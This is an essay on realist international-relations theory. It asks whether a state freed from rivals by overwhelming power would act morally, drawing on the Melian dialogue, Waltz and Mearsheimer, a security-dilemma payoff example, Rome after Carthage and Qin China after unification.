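# Would overwhelming power free a state to act morally?

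## The realist argument that states cannot afford morality

Realism is a school of thought in international relations that explains the conduct of states mainly by power and the need for security. Many realists hold that governments cannot safely follow ordinary morality in their dealings abroad. They argue that no authority stands above states to enforce a treaty between two great powers, or to rescue one when the other attacks, so every government has to put survival first and pursue justice and the good of foreigners only when its safety allows.

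If insecurity is what keeps states from acting morally, a state too strong for anyone to threaten might act on its moral conclusions. These are the judgements about what ought to be done that a government or its public accepts whether or not they serve the state's interest. A government in a world with no rival states might do the same. Rome after it destroyed Carthage, Britain at sea in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1991 all came near to having no serious rival, and some writers expect a country with a long enough lead in artificial intelligence to come nearer still. What to expect of such a state depends on which version of the realist argument one accepts.

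### Two arguments at Melos

Realists like to trace their tradition to an episode in 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta. Athens ruled a naval empire of subject cities around the Aegean. Melos, a small island and a Spartan colony, had refused to join it and had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. Athens then sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers to the island. Before attacking, Athenian envoys tried to persuade the island's leaders to surrender. Thucydides wrote the exchange as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War*.

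The Athenian envoys to Melos refused to discuss justice. They said it comes into question only where neither side can overpower the other, and that everywhere else "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Athens could take the island whenever it liked, yet most of what the envoys went on to say was about danger to Athens. When the Melians offered to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side, the envoys answered that Melian friendship would do more harm than Melian hatred, because the subject cities would take it as a sign of weakness. They said these cities believed that any city still independent was free because it was strong, and that Athens left it alone out of fear. They also said a ruling city has more to fear from rebellious subjects than from a rival empire like Sparta's. Taking Melos, they argued, would make the empire safer as well as larger.

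The Melians also argued from Athens's interest. They said that attacking Melos would drive every neutral city to join Athens's enemies, since each would expect its own turn to come. And because Athens might itself fall one day, it had a stake in preserving the custom that people in danger may appeal to what is fair. The Athenian envoys rejected both arguments. They said that expediency goes with security, while nobody can follow justice and honour without danger, and that the Spartans were not people to take risks for a colony. The Spartans did not come, and some months later the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

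The Athenians make two arguments in the Melian dialogue, and they have opposite consequences for a state with no rivals. The first is that Athens could not safely show mercy, because its subjects were restless and its treaty with Sparta was uneasy. Without the unrest and the enemy, this argument gives no reason to destroy Melos. The second comes late in the dialogue, after the Melians appeal to the gods. The envoys reply that gods and men alike "rule wherever they can" by a necessary law of their nature, and that anyone with the power of Athens would do as Athens does. If they were right about that, the fall of Sparta would only have given Athens more places to rule.

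Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, quoted the line about the strong and the weak in his speech to the World Economic Forum at Davos on 20 January 2026, which the Forum published as *Davos 2026*. He presented it as the motto of a world that he did not want to accept as inevitable, and he won a standing ovation, as Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*. He also gave a politician's version of the security argument. Canada could pursue a foreign policy of values, he said, because it lived under an order of rules that American power helped to sustain. With that order breaking up, "countries earn the right to principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation". Carney is doubling his defence budget, so he has his own reasons to say that principle needs strength, but the claim is about cause and effect, and historical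 evidence can bear on it. He also admitted that the old order had been partly a fiction, since the strongest exempted themselves from its rules when that was convenient. By his account, then, the country with the most freedom to act on principle sometimes used that freedom to break the rules.

Neville Morley, a classicist at the University of Exeter, replied within days in The Conversation's *Mark Carney invoked Thucydides at Davos* (2026). He pointed out that the famous words belong to characters in the dialogue, so we can't assume that Thucydides agreed with them. An essayist for Engelsberg Ideas, in *From Pericles to Davos*, also noticed that Carney seemed to credit the historian with the line, but supposed that Carney knew better. The Athenians may not have believed it themselves, because they wanted to frighten the Melians into surrendering without a fight. The following year they sent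 the expedition to Sicily that ended in catastrophe, as the dialogue's first readers knew. Morley also rejected the comfortable opposite reading, that the dialogue is a moral lesson about imperial arrogance, because one speech would have been enough for that. The dialogue also exposes the Melians' wishful thinking and the willingness of a ruling few to stake a whole city on it.

Given Morley's caution, the dialogue is an early and very clear statement of the realist position, but it is not evidence for a law of politics, and the position needs support from elsewhere. Two months later, in *Thucydides Traps*, Morley recalled another Athenian speech from the same history, in which the speakers explain their empire by fear, honour and interest. An overwhelming lead over rivals might well remove the fear, but honour and interest would remain.

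### From reason of state to the structure of anarchy

Early modern writers called the security argument *raison d'état*, or reason of state, the doctrine that the survival and interest of the state override ordinary morality. The Italian priest Giovanni Botero put the phrase into a book title in 1589, and the German historian Friedrich Meinecke wrote the doctrine's classic history in 1924. Meinecke described raison d'état as the state's first law of motion, the principle from which a statesman learns what he must do to keep the state healthy and strong. He did not think it permitted everything. He saw it as a kind of bridge between the drive for power and moral responsibility, and he knew how easily a ruler could present the first as the second. Frederick the Great is one of his main examples. Frederick wrote a refutation of Machiavelli as crown prince, but within months of becoming king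 of Prussia in 1740 he invaded Silesia, which belonged to Austria.

Classical realists did not need to settle whether Frederick was in danger or just wanted Silesia, because they traced the pursuit of power to human nature. Hans Morgenthau, the most influential of them in the United States, held that all politics is a struggle for power because people crave it. Structural realists, or neorealists, instead hold that the architecture of the international system compels states to pursue power, according to an Oxford University Press study guide for students.

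Kenneth Waltz founded the structural school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which starts from how a political system is ordered. A state is hierarchical, with courts and police above its citizens, but the system of states is anarchic, meaning that no authority above them can enforce agreements or protect them. Dunne and Schmidt (2014) caution in a textbook chapter that anarchy here does not mean chaos. An anarchic system can be peaceful for decades.

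The next step in the argument is self-help. Waltz assumed only that states want, at a minimum, to survive. Since nobody else guarantees their survival, each must rely on its own arms and economy and on whatever allies it can find, and must watch what the others gain. A trade agreement that enriches two countries may still endanger the one that gains less, if the other spends its extra gains on weapons. Governments therefore pass up deals that would benefit both sides. The argument doesn't require anyone to be wicked, which Waltz thought was its main advance on Morgenthau. His 1988 essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* derives the struggle for power from competition without an arbiter among states that may want only to be safe.

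The argument does not require leaders to be clever, because Waltz added a selection process borrowed from market economics. Firms that ignore their costs go bankrupt, and the survivors imitate whatever succeeds. Likewise, states that neglect their strength lose territory and influence, and in the worst case they disappear, as Poland did when three neighbours with larger armies divided it up between 1772 and 1795. On this account, a ruler who put conscience ahead of strength would either change course or lose influence. Selection is the weakest step in the argument because, as Waltz conceded, states die far less often than firms do. A government that can survive its blunders can presumably survive some moral restraint too.

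Waltz wrote that under anarchy security is the highest end, and that states can safely seek other goals only once their survival is assured. Realists usually repeat the first claim, but the second is the part of his book that bears most directly on overwhelming power, because it implies that a state that became safe would be free to pursue other goals. His examples of those goals are tranquillity, profit and power, and do not include justice.

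John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reached grimmer conclusions from similar materials. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued from five assumptions:

1. Great powers are the main actors in world politics, and they live under anarchy.
2. Every great power has some military means of hurting the others.
3. No government can be certain of another's intentions, today or in ten years.
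4. Survival is the first goal of every great power.
5. Great powers are rational: their leaders think about how to survive, and about how other governments will respond.

None of the five assumptions mentions aggression, but together they give states a reason to compete for power. A neighbour can hurt you, and you cannot know that it never will, so you have reason to fear it. Nobody will come if it attacks, so you must look after yourself. The surest way is to be much stronger, which protects you whatever the neighbour intends. The neighbour's leaders reason the same way and see your preparations as a threat. Each side then looks for chances to gain power at the other's expense, and a rational government has no reason to stop before it dominates the system. Peter Gowan, reviewing the theory in *A Calculus of Power*, explained that, according to the theory, a great power that fails to pursue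 hegemony puts its survival at risk.

Mearsheimer (2026) still holds this view. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* treats 226 years of great power competition as endemic to the system of modern states. "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", he writes, in a sentence that the editors of India's World quoted in a digest of the same title. The argument depends most on the third assumption, that states cannot be sure of one another's intentions. But being unsure what a neighbour intends is different from expecting the worst, and a rational government that is merely unsure would ask how likely an attack is before it armed without limit. The force of this objection depends on what happens to a state that guesses wrong, which is easier to see with numbers.

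### The security dilemma in numbers

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis analysed it with simple games in a 1978 article. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to arm or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's comes first in each pair.

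| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither government is greedy. Both like mutual restraint best, and it is worth 4 to each. Arming alone is worth 3, because weapons cost money and sour relations, and an arms race is worth 2. Holding back while the neighbour arms is a disaster, worth 0. Suppose A's leaders think B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So A should hold back only if *p* is greater than two thirds, and leaders who think their neighbour is 60 percent likely to hold back will arm. If B's leaders think the same way, both countries get 2 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint.

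The threshold depends on *s*, A's payoff when it holds back and B arms (0 in the table). A should hold back if *p* is greater than (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*). If B would use its new weapons to conquer A, *s* might be −7, and A's leaders would have to be more than 90 percent sure that B will hold back. At *s* = 1 they need only be more than 50 percent sure. At *s* = 2, A is so strong that a hostile surprise leaves it no worse off than an arms race would, so holding back is the better choice if there is any chance that B will do the same. This is the most favourable case for overwhelming power.

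Whether A arms also depends on what it wants. If A's leaders covet B's territory, arming alone might be worth 5 to A instead of 3. At *s* = 2, holding back is then worth 2 + 2*p* and arming is worth 2 + 3*p*, so A arms however much it trusts its neighbour. While both are in danger, a frightened state and a greedy one can behave the same way, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart. If each had a safe lead, they should behave differently, which is why the few states in history that gained such a lead are worth so much attention.

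Jervis identified two further conditions that affect the security dilemma. If defence is easier than attack, a state can protect itself without acquiring the means to conquer anyone. If other governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can arm for defence without alarming them. The dilemma almost disappears when both conditions hold, and several moderately strong countries can be safe at once. When neither holds, a state that makes itself safer endangers others.

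### How much power is enough

Realists disagree about how often the kinder conditions hold. Defensive realists, of whom Waltz is the usual example, think a sensible state wants only an appropriate amount of power. Too little invites attack, but too much frightens other governments into arming and allying against the state, as they did against Napoleon and twice against Germany. On this view, a state that tries to dominate the system usually ends up less safe. Jack Snyder, another defensive realist, traced such attempts to domestic coalitions of interest groups that use myths about security to win public support for expansion.

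Offensive realists think this too hopeful, and Mearsheimer gives two reasons. Nobody can say how large a margin of power is safe, such as whether a state needs to be two or three times as strong as its nearest rival. The rival may also grow faster over the next twenty years, whatever the margin is now. He concludes that a prudent state gains power when it can, and that only a hegemon, a state that dominates its system, can be content with things as they are. He argues that oceans make it nearly impossible for one state to dominate the globe, unless it acquires a nuclear superiority that would let it devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The most a great power can ordinarily hope for is to dominate its own region. The United States is the only modern state to have done so, and it has still worked to prevent any other country from dominating another region.

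Defensive and offensive realists disagree about when a state gains latitude, the range of policies it can choose without endangering its survival. Defensive realists think a well-protected country may already have plenty, and that a bid for supremacy would reduce it by making enemies. Offensive realists think a state gains latitude only very late in its rise to power, and that a government that believes itself safe is probably wrong.

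Mearsheimer grants that great powers may pursue goals other than security, as long as these do not conflict with the logic of the balance of power, but he offers little on which goals they will or should choose. Haro Karkour of Cardiff University criticizes this omission in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory* (2026), arguing that the theory sets limits dictated by survival and gives policymakers little moral guidance on the consequences. The omission might be tolerable for a country in constant danger, but the theory contains almost nothing about the situation of a country that has escaped that danger.

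### Other schools, and degrees of pressure

In notes on Waltz published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a lecturer remarks that several lines of criticism lead to the same conclusion, that more is possible in politics than Waltz's theory allows. Two rival schools have tried to describe these other possibilities.

Liberal theorists of international relations object to treating all states as alike. They explain a country's conduct by its domestic interests, its type of regime, its trade and the international institutions it has joined, so what governments want varies from country to country. Some add that democracies seldom if ever fight one another. Liberals see danger as one of several influences on policy, and think a state that lost all its enemies would still want whatever its strongest domestic groups wanted.

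Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states take their interests to be. They think anarchy has no fixed consequences because, as Alexander Wendt argued, governments that have learned to see each other as friends will live under it quite differently from governments that have learned to be enemies. If they are right, we can learn little about a dominant state from its power alone, without also knowing what kind of country its people believe it to be.

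Arnold Wolfers, an earlier realist, had already conceded much of this in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962), where he compared states to people in a house. If the house is on fire, nearly everyone runs for the door, and we can predict this without knowing anything about their characters. If it is only overheated, some leave, some open a window and some stay in their chairs, so their characters matter a great deal. The pressure on states varies in the same way, from mortal danger to hardly any worries. A theory built on compulsion should therefore predict the behavior of endangered states well and that of secure states badly.

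Wolfers also argued that even a frightened government chooses how much safety to seek and what to sacrifice for it, a point realists have found harder to accept. When a government calls a policy necessary, it is judging that a certain gain in security is worth a certain amount of someone's suffering, and that is a moral judgement whether or not the government calls it one. If Wolfers is right, states that plead necessity have been making moral choices all along, and overwhelming power would mainly deprive them of that excuse.

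In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), Stephen Krasner studied how American governments dealt with investments in raw materials abroad. He found that officials often let American companies lose their property without much resistance. They used force when they feared communism, sometimes where neither the economic stake nor the threat to American territory could explain the effort. The war in Vietnam was the most extreme case. Krasner concluded that only very strong states can pursue ideological aims, because weaker states must use their resources to protect their territory and economy.

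Krasner's argument is too strong as a flat rule, because weak states do crusade. Revolutionary Iran carried its war into Iraq in 1982, after it had recovered most of its own land, and fought on for six more years despite ruinous losses. The argument is plausible if it means only that crusading hurts weak states more than strong ones, and that version fits both Waltz's qualification and Wolfers's house. But power frees a state to act on bad convictions as well as good ones. American power let the United States act on its anticommunism through coups and a long war in Asia.

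### What to expect of a state without rivals

Put these arguments together and they yield four different predictions about a state that no longer has anyone to fear.

An overwhelmingly powerful state may act on its moral conclusions, which is the hopeful reading of Waltz's qualification, of the game at *s* = 2 and of Carney's speech. This reading assumes that the government or its public already held such conclusions and that danger was the main thing in the way, a premise the realists do not supply. If the prediction is true, costly moral policies should appear as a threat fades and shrink when a new one arrives.

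A state with overwhelming power may instead follow whatever its domestic politics favours. Liberals would expect this, and so did Waltz. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he wrote of the United States that without counterweights a country's internal impulses prevail, whether liberal or not. A well-organised moral movement might then get much of what it wants, and so might an arms industry. Policy would change with the governing coalition while the country's security stayed the same.

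A state's interests may grow with its power, as the envoys at Melos said. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that as a state becomes stronger, it tries to extend its control over territory, other governments and the world economy. If so, gaining power would not make it safer, because each gain would bring new things to protect. One sign of this is a government describing as vital something it was content to ignore when it was weaker.

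A state with overwhelming power may also lose restraints that its rivals had imposed. The Melians came close to this argument when they warned Athens that attacking them would turn the other neutral cities against it. A state with a serious competitor has to keep its promises, because disappointed allies can change sides, and it has some reason to treat its subjects decently, because the competitor may offer to liberate them. Once the competitor is gone, the state has less reason to behave well, so one would expect the same government to treat the same people worse after its victory than before.

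More than one of these predictions can be true of a single country, even in a single decade. The first two are especially hard to separate, since a moral conclusion becomes policy only when somebody with votes or influence pushes for it. To tell the predictions apart in a given case, one has to know how secure the state's lead was and whether its leaders believed in it. One has to know what moral claim somebody put to them, since a government cannot accept or reject a demand that nobody has made. It matters how much sacrifice the claim required and from whom, because a good deed that requires little is poor evidence for any of the predictions. One also has to know who or what decided the outcome, such as a ruler, a parliament, a movement, a budget or a foreign threat.

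Athens was overwhelmingly stronger than the island of Melos but not at all secure against Sparta or its own subjects, so its envoys' plea of danger was at least arguable. The Melians asked only to be left neutral. The envoys had to guess what other cities would think if Athens agreed, and the Melians disputed that guess, which nobody tested. Thucydides records no debate at Athens about killing the Melian men. He does record one eleven years earlier about Mytilene, a subject city that had revolted. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all its grown men, reconsidered overnight, and on the second day spared everyone except those it held responsible. The speaker for mercy argued from expediency and declined to appeal to pity. Athens was openly at war with Sparta at the time, whereas it was formally at peace with Sparta when it destroyed Melos.

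## Rome after Carthage and China under the Qin

Athens lost its war with Sparta, so nobody found out how it would have treated its subjects with no enemy to fear. Rome destroyed its main rival, Carthage, in 146 BC, and the Chinese kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC. Writers in both countries complained about what came next, and modern scholars have developed two explanations of why a state might behave worse once it is safe.

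### The quarrel over sparing Carthage

Carthage was a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia. Its general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and stayed for fifteen years. Under the peace of 201 BC, Carthage had to pay Rome every year for fifty years and could not fight outside its borders without Roman consent. Rome then went to war with the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean. Polybius, a Greek who had lived for years among Roman nobles as a hostage, wrote *The Histories* to explain Rome's success to his fellow Greeks. He wrote that nearly the whole world had fallen under Roman rule in less than fifty-three years.

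By the 150s BC Carthage was rich again. Cato the Elder, an old senator, went there on an embassy around 152 BC and came home convinced that Rome had to destroy it. Plutarch wrote some 250 years later, in *Life of Cato the Elder*, that Cato dropped a fresh African fig in the Senate and remarked that it came from a country three days' sail away. Cato ended every speech, whatever the subject, by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and Scipio Nasica ended his by saying that it must be spared.

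In Plutarch's account, Cato and Nasica disagreed about what fear does to a powerful people. Nasica thought success had already made the Romans unruly and wanted to keep Carthage to restrain them, since it was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong to despise. Cato agreed that the people were drunk with power, but thought this made it too dangerous to leave an old enemy standing. He wanted to remove every outside threat so that the Romans would be free to correct their faults at home. Of the four predictions about a state without rivals, Cato's is the hopeful one.

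The debate between Cato and Nasica may not have happened as reported. In *Carthago Delenda Est*, Vogel-Weidemann (1989) notes that Cato's slogan took its familiar Latin form only around 1800. She also reports the view of several scholars that hardly anyone in 150 BC would have recommended keeping an enemy to preserve peace at home. On this view, a later author, possibly the Greek philosopher Posidonius, attributed the argument to Nasica after Rome's troubles had become obvious. In the ancient summary of Livy's lost books, Nasica makes a simpler argument, that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war. Polybius wrote that senators quarrelled so much over how the war would look abroad that they nearly gave it up.

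The Senate faced a moral claim, or at least a legal one, and many senators cared enough about appearances to wait for a pretext. Carthage had been losing land for decades to Rome's ally Massinissa, the king of Numidia, and Roman arbitrators nearly always took his side. When Carthage finally fought back without Rome's permission, Rome had its pretext and declared war in 149 BC. It destroyed the city after a three-year siege. The demand for a just cause probably delayed the war but did not prevent it.

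Polybius gave fear as Rome's reason for the war, and many modern historians have believed him, but William Harris, a historian of Roman imperialism, saw a cold-blooded decision. He found no strong reason to think that Rome's leaders believed the war was defensive. They did have some things to worry about. Carthage's payments to Rome were ending, and with them much of Rome's hold over Carthaginian politics. Excavations suggest that Carthage fully developed its harbours only in its last fifty years. Rome had just fought a hard war in Spain, and a rising was beginning in Macedonia. But Carthage had no strong allies, and it handed over its weapons before the siege began. The Senate went to war even though most defensive realists would call Rome's lead ample.

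### Sallust's explanation of the decline

About a century later the historian Sallust, a former senator, wrote that Rome had gone wrong when Carthage fell. In *The War with Jugurtha*, he says the Senate and people had governed together with moderation until then, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". When the fear lifted, the nobles abused their rank and the people abused their liberty. A few men controlled the treasury, the provinces and the public offices, and generals shared the spoils of war with their friends. While soldiers were away on campaign, powerful neighbours drove their parents and small children off the land. In *Catiline's War*, he describes the same decline as a corruption of character. Men who had borne danger easily could not cope with leisure and wealth, and came to value friends by their usefulness.

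The political theorist Neal Wood named this idea "Sallust's theorem" in a 1995 article that traced it through later political thought. Ioannis Evrigenis called it "negative association" and made it part of a general account of why people act together. A reviewer of his *Fear of Enemies and Collective Action* (2009) defined the term as collective action by people who identify themselves in opposition to others. People who agree on little else can still fear the same enemy. *Carthage Must Be Saved*, a chapter on Nasica and Sallust (Evrigenis 2009), begins with Plutarch's remark that no government has ever been free of rivalry, because even friendships involve us in enmities. If Plutarch is right, a people who lose their foreign enemy will find enemies at home.

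The theorem makes sense as a matter of prudence. Every noble would like more land and honours. While a hostile army might appear at the gates, he can see that he could lose everything because of a feud or a stolen payroll, so he holds back and helps to punish those who don't. Once the danger has gone, holding back still means giving up land and honours he could have gained, but it no longer protects him.

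It is less secure as history, because ancient authors disagreed about when the trouble began. Livy blamed the luxuries that an army brought home from Asia in 187 BC. Two fragments of Diodorus, a Greek historian who was probably following Polybius, date the change to 168 BC, when Rome broke the kingdom of Macedon. Diodorus was also describing a different change, in how Rome treated foreigners. He says that Rome was merciful to defeated peoples while it was rising, but then began to rule by terror and destroy famous cities, including Corinth and Carthage. If he is right, Rome became crueller abroad before Carthage fell, but after defeating its last great rival in the east.

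Paleo-Paz (2023) shows in *Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean* that Sallust kept changing the date of Rome's decline. In his first book, the real ruin comes only when Lucius Sulla seizes the state by force in the 80s BC. In his second, discord starts as soon as the fear of Carthage ends. In the unfinished *Histories*, he traces the cause to human nature and describes an earlier cycle. Romans had lived in harmony while they feared the Etruscans, their neighbours to the north, but when that fear passed, the patricians oppressed the common people until the commoners walked out of the city. The walkouts won them their own officials, the tribunes, and in time access to the highest office. So in Sallust's account, the loss of an enemy had once led, through a bitter quarrel, to a fairer constitution.

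Rome also kept acquiring new enemies, which allows a rough test. Sallust reports that some citizens feared for their freedom after a Roman army surrendered in Numidia in 109 BC. A few years later migrating Germanic tribes destroyed several Roman armies, and frightened voters made Gaius Marius consul five years in a row. Political murder returned to Rome within about a year of his final victory, as the theorem predicts. But fear did not unite the Romans in 88 BC, when King Mithridates of Pontus overran their province in Asia, because their politicians valued the war as a prize. Sulla and Marius both wanted the command, and Sulla marched his army on Rome to keep it.

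Sallust's literary models are another reason for caution. Levene's *Sallust's Catiline and Cato the Censor* (2009) discusses his debt to Cato, who was already comparing his contemporaries with their virtuous ancestors while Carthage still existed. Koutroumpas's *Metus Hostilis as a Factor of Roman History According to Sallust* (1988) judged the theory more Greek than Roman and noted that scholars have traced its origin to Aristotle's *Politics*. Sallust may therefore have adopted his explanation before he had evidence for it. Ancient writers also accuse him of plundering the African province he governed for Julius Caesar.

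Roman politics did turn violent after 146 BC. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to reclaim public land that the rich had occupied beyond the legal limit and give it to poor citizens. Senators and their friends stood to lose land, and a crowd of senators and their followers beat him to death along with many of his supporters. Later Romans remembered the killing as the start of their civil bloodshed. Historians are less sure than they used to be that small farmers were disappearing, because surveys of the Italian countryside have found many small farms from the period.

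Polybius knew that Romans pulled together when danger threatened from abroad and often grew insolent once it had passed. He expected the constitution to contain this insolence, because consuls, Senate and people could each block the others if one overreached. Later in the same book, he made a gloomier forecast that proved more accurate. In a passage that Novo Scriptorium's *Polybius on the decay of states* (2020) reprints, he wrote that long prosperity and uncontested supremacy would make citizens extravagant and fierce in their rivalries.

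Some Romans did try to put things right, as Cato had hoped. In 149 BC Rome set up a permanent court to try governors who extorted money from the provinces, and Gaius Gracchus, Tiberius's brother, strengthened it in the 120s. But he also moved the juries from senators to a wealthy class that included the tax contractors. Around 92 BC such a jury convicted Rutilius Rufus, an official who had protected the people of Asia from those contractors. He went into exile in Asia, where the people he was convicted of robbing welcomed him.

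### Hui's argument about war and citizenship

The Chinese philosopher Mencius had said much the same as Sallust in the fourth century BC. He taught that a state with no threat of foreign invasion will usually perish, because people survive in adversity and perish in comfort. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, uses the passage as an epigraph, but her *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* explains China's history mainly by what rulers had to give in order to fight, rather than by comfort.

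During Mencius's lifetime, in what historians call the Warring States period, seven large kingdoms were fighting for supremacy in what is now northern and central China. Nobles in chariots had once decided battles, but armies now consisted of masses of foot soldiers, and kings needed peasants to fill the ranks and grow the grain. Hui borrows from Charles Tilly, an American sociologist who argued that European rulers built strong states to wage war and often had to bargain with their subjects for money and men. In her view, the same process gave China a bureaucracy and a form of citizenship long before Europe had either.

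Hui (2005) uses "citizenship rights" to mean things like kings' grants of land to peasants and written law that applied to nobles as well as commoners, rather than votes or parliaments. Scholars could criticise one ruler and then take their advice to another, and Mencius told a king that killing a tyrant was not regicide. Peasants could move too, at least sometimes. King Hui of Liang complained to Mencius that his population was not growing even though he took better care of his people than the neighbouring kings did. *The Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of writings on government from Qin, includes a proposal to attract farmers from neighbouring kingdoms with land, houses and three generations of freedom from military service.

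All of this depended on there being several kingdoms. Once one of them conquered the rest, Hui argues, the emperor no longer had to compete for his subjects' loyalty and could take back what earlier kings had conceded. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui asks why one state conquered the others in China while European states kept one another in check. Part of her answer is that Chinese rulers adopted what she calls self-strengthening reforms, which built up the state's own power to tax and conscript, while kings in early modern Europe weakened their states by relying on mercenaries and bankers. Qin reformed most thoroughly, so the bargain with the peasants helped it conquer the other kingdoms, and that conquest ended the bargain.

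### What the Qin did with victory

The king of Qin conquered the last of his six rivals in 221 BC and took the title of First Emperor. The Xiongnu, nomads on the northern steppe, could raid his borders, but nobody could conquer him. Sima Qian, the court historian of the following dynasty, the Han, wrote an account of the emperor's reign about a century later. In 215 BC the emperor sent a general north with 300,000 men, who drove the Xiongnu from the grazing lands inside the great bend of the Yellow River. Other armies pushed south towards modern Guangzhou and Vietnam, and another Han text gives their strength as 500,000. More than 700,000 convicts worked on the emperor's palace and tomb. In 213 BC he ordered private owners to hand over most works of history, poetry and philosophy for burning. He also imposed the death penalty on anyone who used the past to criticise the present.

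Barbieri-Low (2019), in *Coerced Migration and Resettlement in the Qin Imperial Expansion*, cites Sima Qian's record that the emperor also moved more than a million people to settle the northern and southern frontiers between 213 and 210 BC. The northern campaign had at least some defensive purpose, but it is hard to find one for the southern campaign, which gave the empire a long new frontier to garrison.

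Barbieri-Low accepts that the deportations happened but doubts the reported numbers. The Chinese character *wan* can mean ten thousand or just a great many. China had perhaps 25 to 30 million people, so a million settlers would have been about one person in every 25 to 30, which he considers possible but probably exaggerated. He thinks the reported death tolls from Qin's earlier wars, such as 400,000 prisoners killed after the battle of Changping, are unrealistic, and suggests dividing such figures by five or ten. Doing the same to the million settlers would give 100,000 to 200,000. Historians of Assyria, another empire that moved whole populations, can check the kings' boasts against administrative records, which confirm the deportations but usually give smaller numbers. Historians of Qin have only a handful of such records.

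Qin had behaved in much the same way before it won, which is a more serious difficulty for Hui's argument than the numbers. Unification may have changed the scale of Qin's coercion more than its nature. Barbieri-Low traces Qin's removals of conquered peoples back to at least the seventh century BC. In 286 BC, while it still had powerful rivals, Qin expelled the inhabitants of a conquered district and replaced them with its own recruits and pardoned criminals. It had reason to bargain with its own peasants but little reason to bargain with people whose land it wanted.

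Dingxin Zhao, a sociologist, argues in *The Confucian-Legalist State* that war itself made Qin absolutist, and he dismisses similarities between ancient China and Europe as superficial. Hui, in *The Confucian Legalist State*, a review of his book, replies that his analysis is very consistent with hers, because he too traces the state to competition in war. *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, from The Scholar's Stage, raises the different objection that sixteenth-century Japan and India after the collapse of Mughal power also had rival states, and elites who could move between them, but did not develop Western-style representative institutions. Hui claims much less than that for ancient China. Still, the objection shows that a ruler under pressure can get more out of his people by coercion as well as by concessions. Qin used both, rewarding soldiers with rank for each enemy they killed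 and punishing whole groups of households for one member's crime.

Qin's political thought contained a reason to relax its harsh laws after the conquest. The History Reader's *The First Emperor and the Unification of China* quotes Lord Shang, the minister who designed those laws in the fourth century BC, on King Wu, the virtuous founder of an earlier dynasty. King Wu had taken the world by force but "later held it by righteousness". Lord Shang thought his own age was different because every great state was at war. Once Qin's conquest had ended those wars in 221 BC, a minister could have concluded that the time for righteousness had come, but the First Emperor kept the harsh laws.

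Unification ended more than two centuries of war among the kingdoms, as ordinary people had badly wanted. The emperor collected weapons from across the empire, melted them down for bells and statues, and boasted in stone inscriptions that he had brought peace to the common people. He was not an impartial judge of his own rule, but Jia Yi, a Han official and a severe critic of the Qin, agreed that people worn out by war had welcomed him and looked to him with hope. Jia Yi criticized him for continuing to rule like a conqueror after he had defeated all his rivals.

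Han writers had reason to blacken the dynasty that theirs had replaced. The Han historian Sima Qian says the revolt that brought down the Qin began in 209 BC, when heavy rain delayed conscripts on their way to the frontier and they rebelled because the penalty for arriving late was death. In 1975 archaeologists opened the grave of a Qin official at Shuihudi and found legal texts on bamboo strips. Under these laws, labourers who reported late were reprimanded or fined, and rain could excuse them altogether. Soldiers may have faced stricter rules, so the strips do not prove Sima Qian wrong, but they suggest that Qin subjects dealt with clerks and fixed penalties more often than with a tyrant's whims. Both the Han histories and the strips describe a government that demanded a great deal of labour, and the dynasty fell within fifteen years of its victory.

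### Fear and dependence

Sallust and Hui can both explain why a state might treat people worse after it has defeated its rivals, but they disagree about whom the rivals had restrained. For Sallust, fear of a nearby enemy keeps the powerful from plundering the treasury and seizing one another's land. For Hui, the powerful may be perfectly disciplined, and the ruler treats ordinary people decently because he depends on their grain and their sons, which they might take to another kingdom.

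If Sallust is right, the leaders of a state without rivals should start to embezzle and feud, and private interests would defeat any policy that required shared sacrifice, including a moral one. The state would weaken until it had an enemy to fear again, so the decay might eventually correct itself. If Hui is right, a state without rivals could stay orderly and efficient for a long time while it withdrew the concessions it had made to its subjects. The subjects would regain those concessions only when their rulers needed or feared them again, and rulers who could replace citizens' labour with AI might never need them.

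While the First Emperor lived, Qin looked more like Hui's state than Sallust's. He kept his ministers and generals in line, standardised weights, measures and writing, and demanded more from his subjects than ever. After he died in 210 BC, courtiers forged an order that drove his heir to suicide. Rome, whose nobles were soon killing one another, looks more like Sallust's state, but the state's dependence on its citizens may have mattered there too. In 167 BC the plunder of Macedon allowed Rome to stop collecting its direct tax from citizens, and Roman wars supplied slaves to work the estates of the rich. But Rome still needed citizens as soldiers, and they knew it. Tribunes imprisoned the consuls in disputes over conscription in 151 and 138 BC.

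The danger a ruler faces and his need for his subjects' help usually rise and fall together, so the best evidence comes from periods when one changes without the other. A ruler who faces a dangerous enemy but fights with mercenaries has reason to be afraid but little reason to bargain with his subjects. If his nobles stayed honest while his peasants lost their rights, that would support the view that fear kept the nobles honest and that the peasants' rights had depended on the ruler's need for them.

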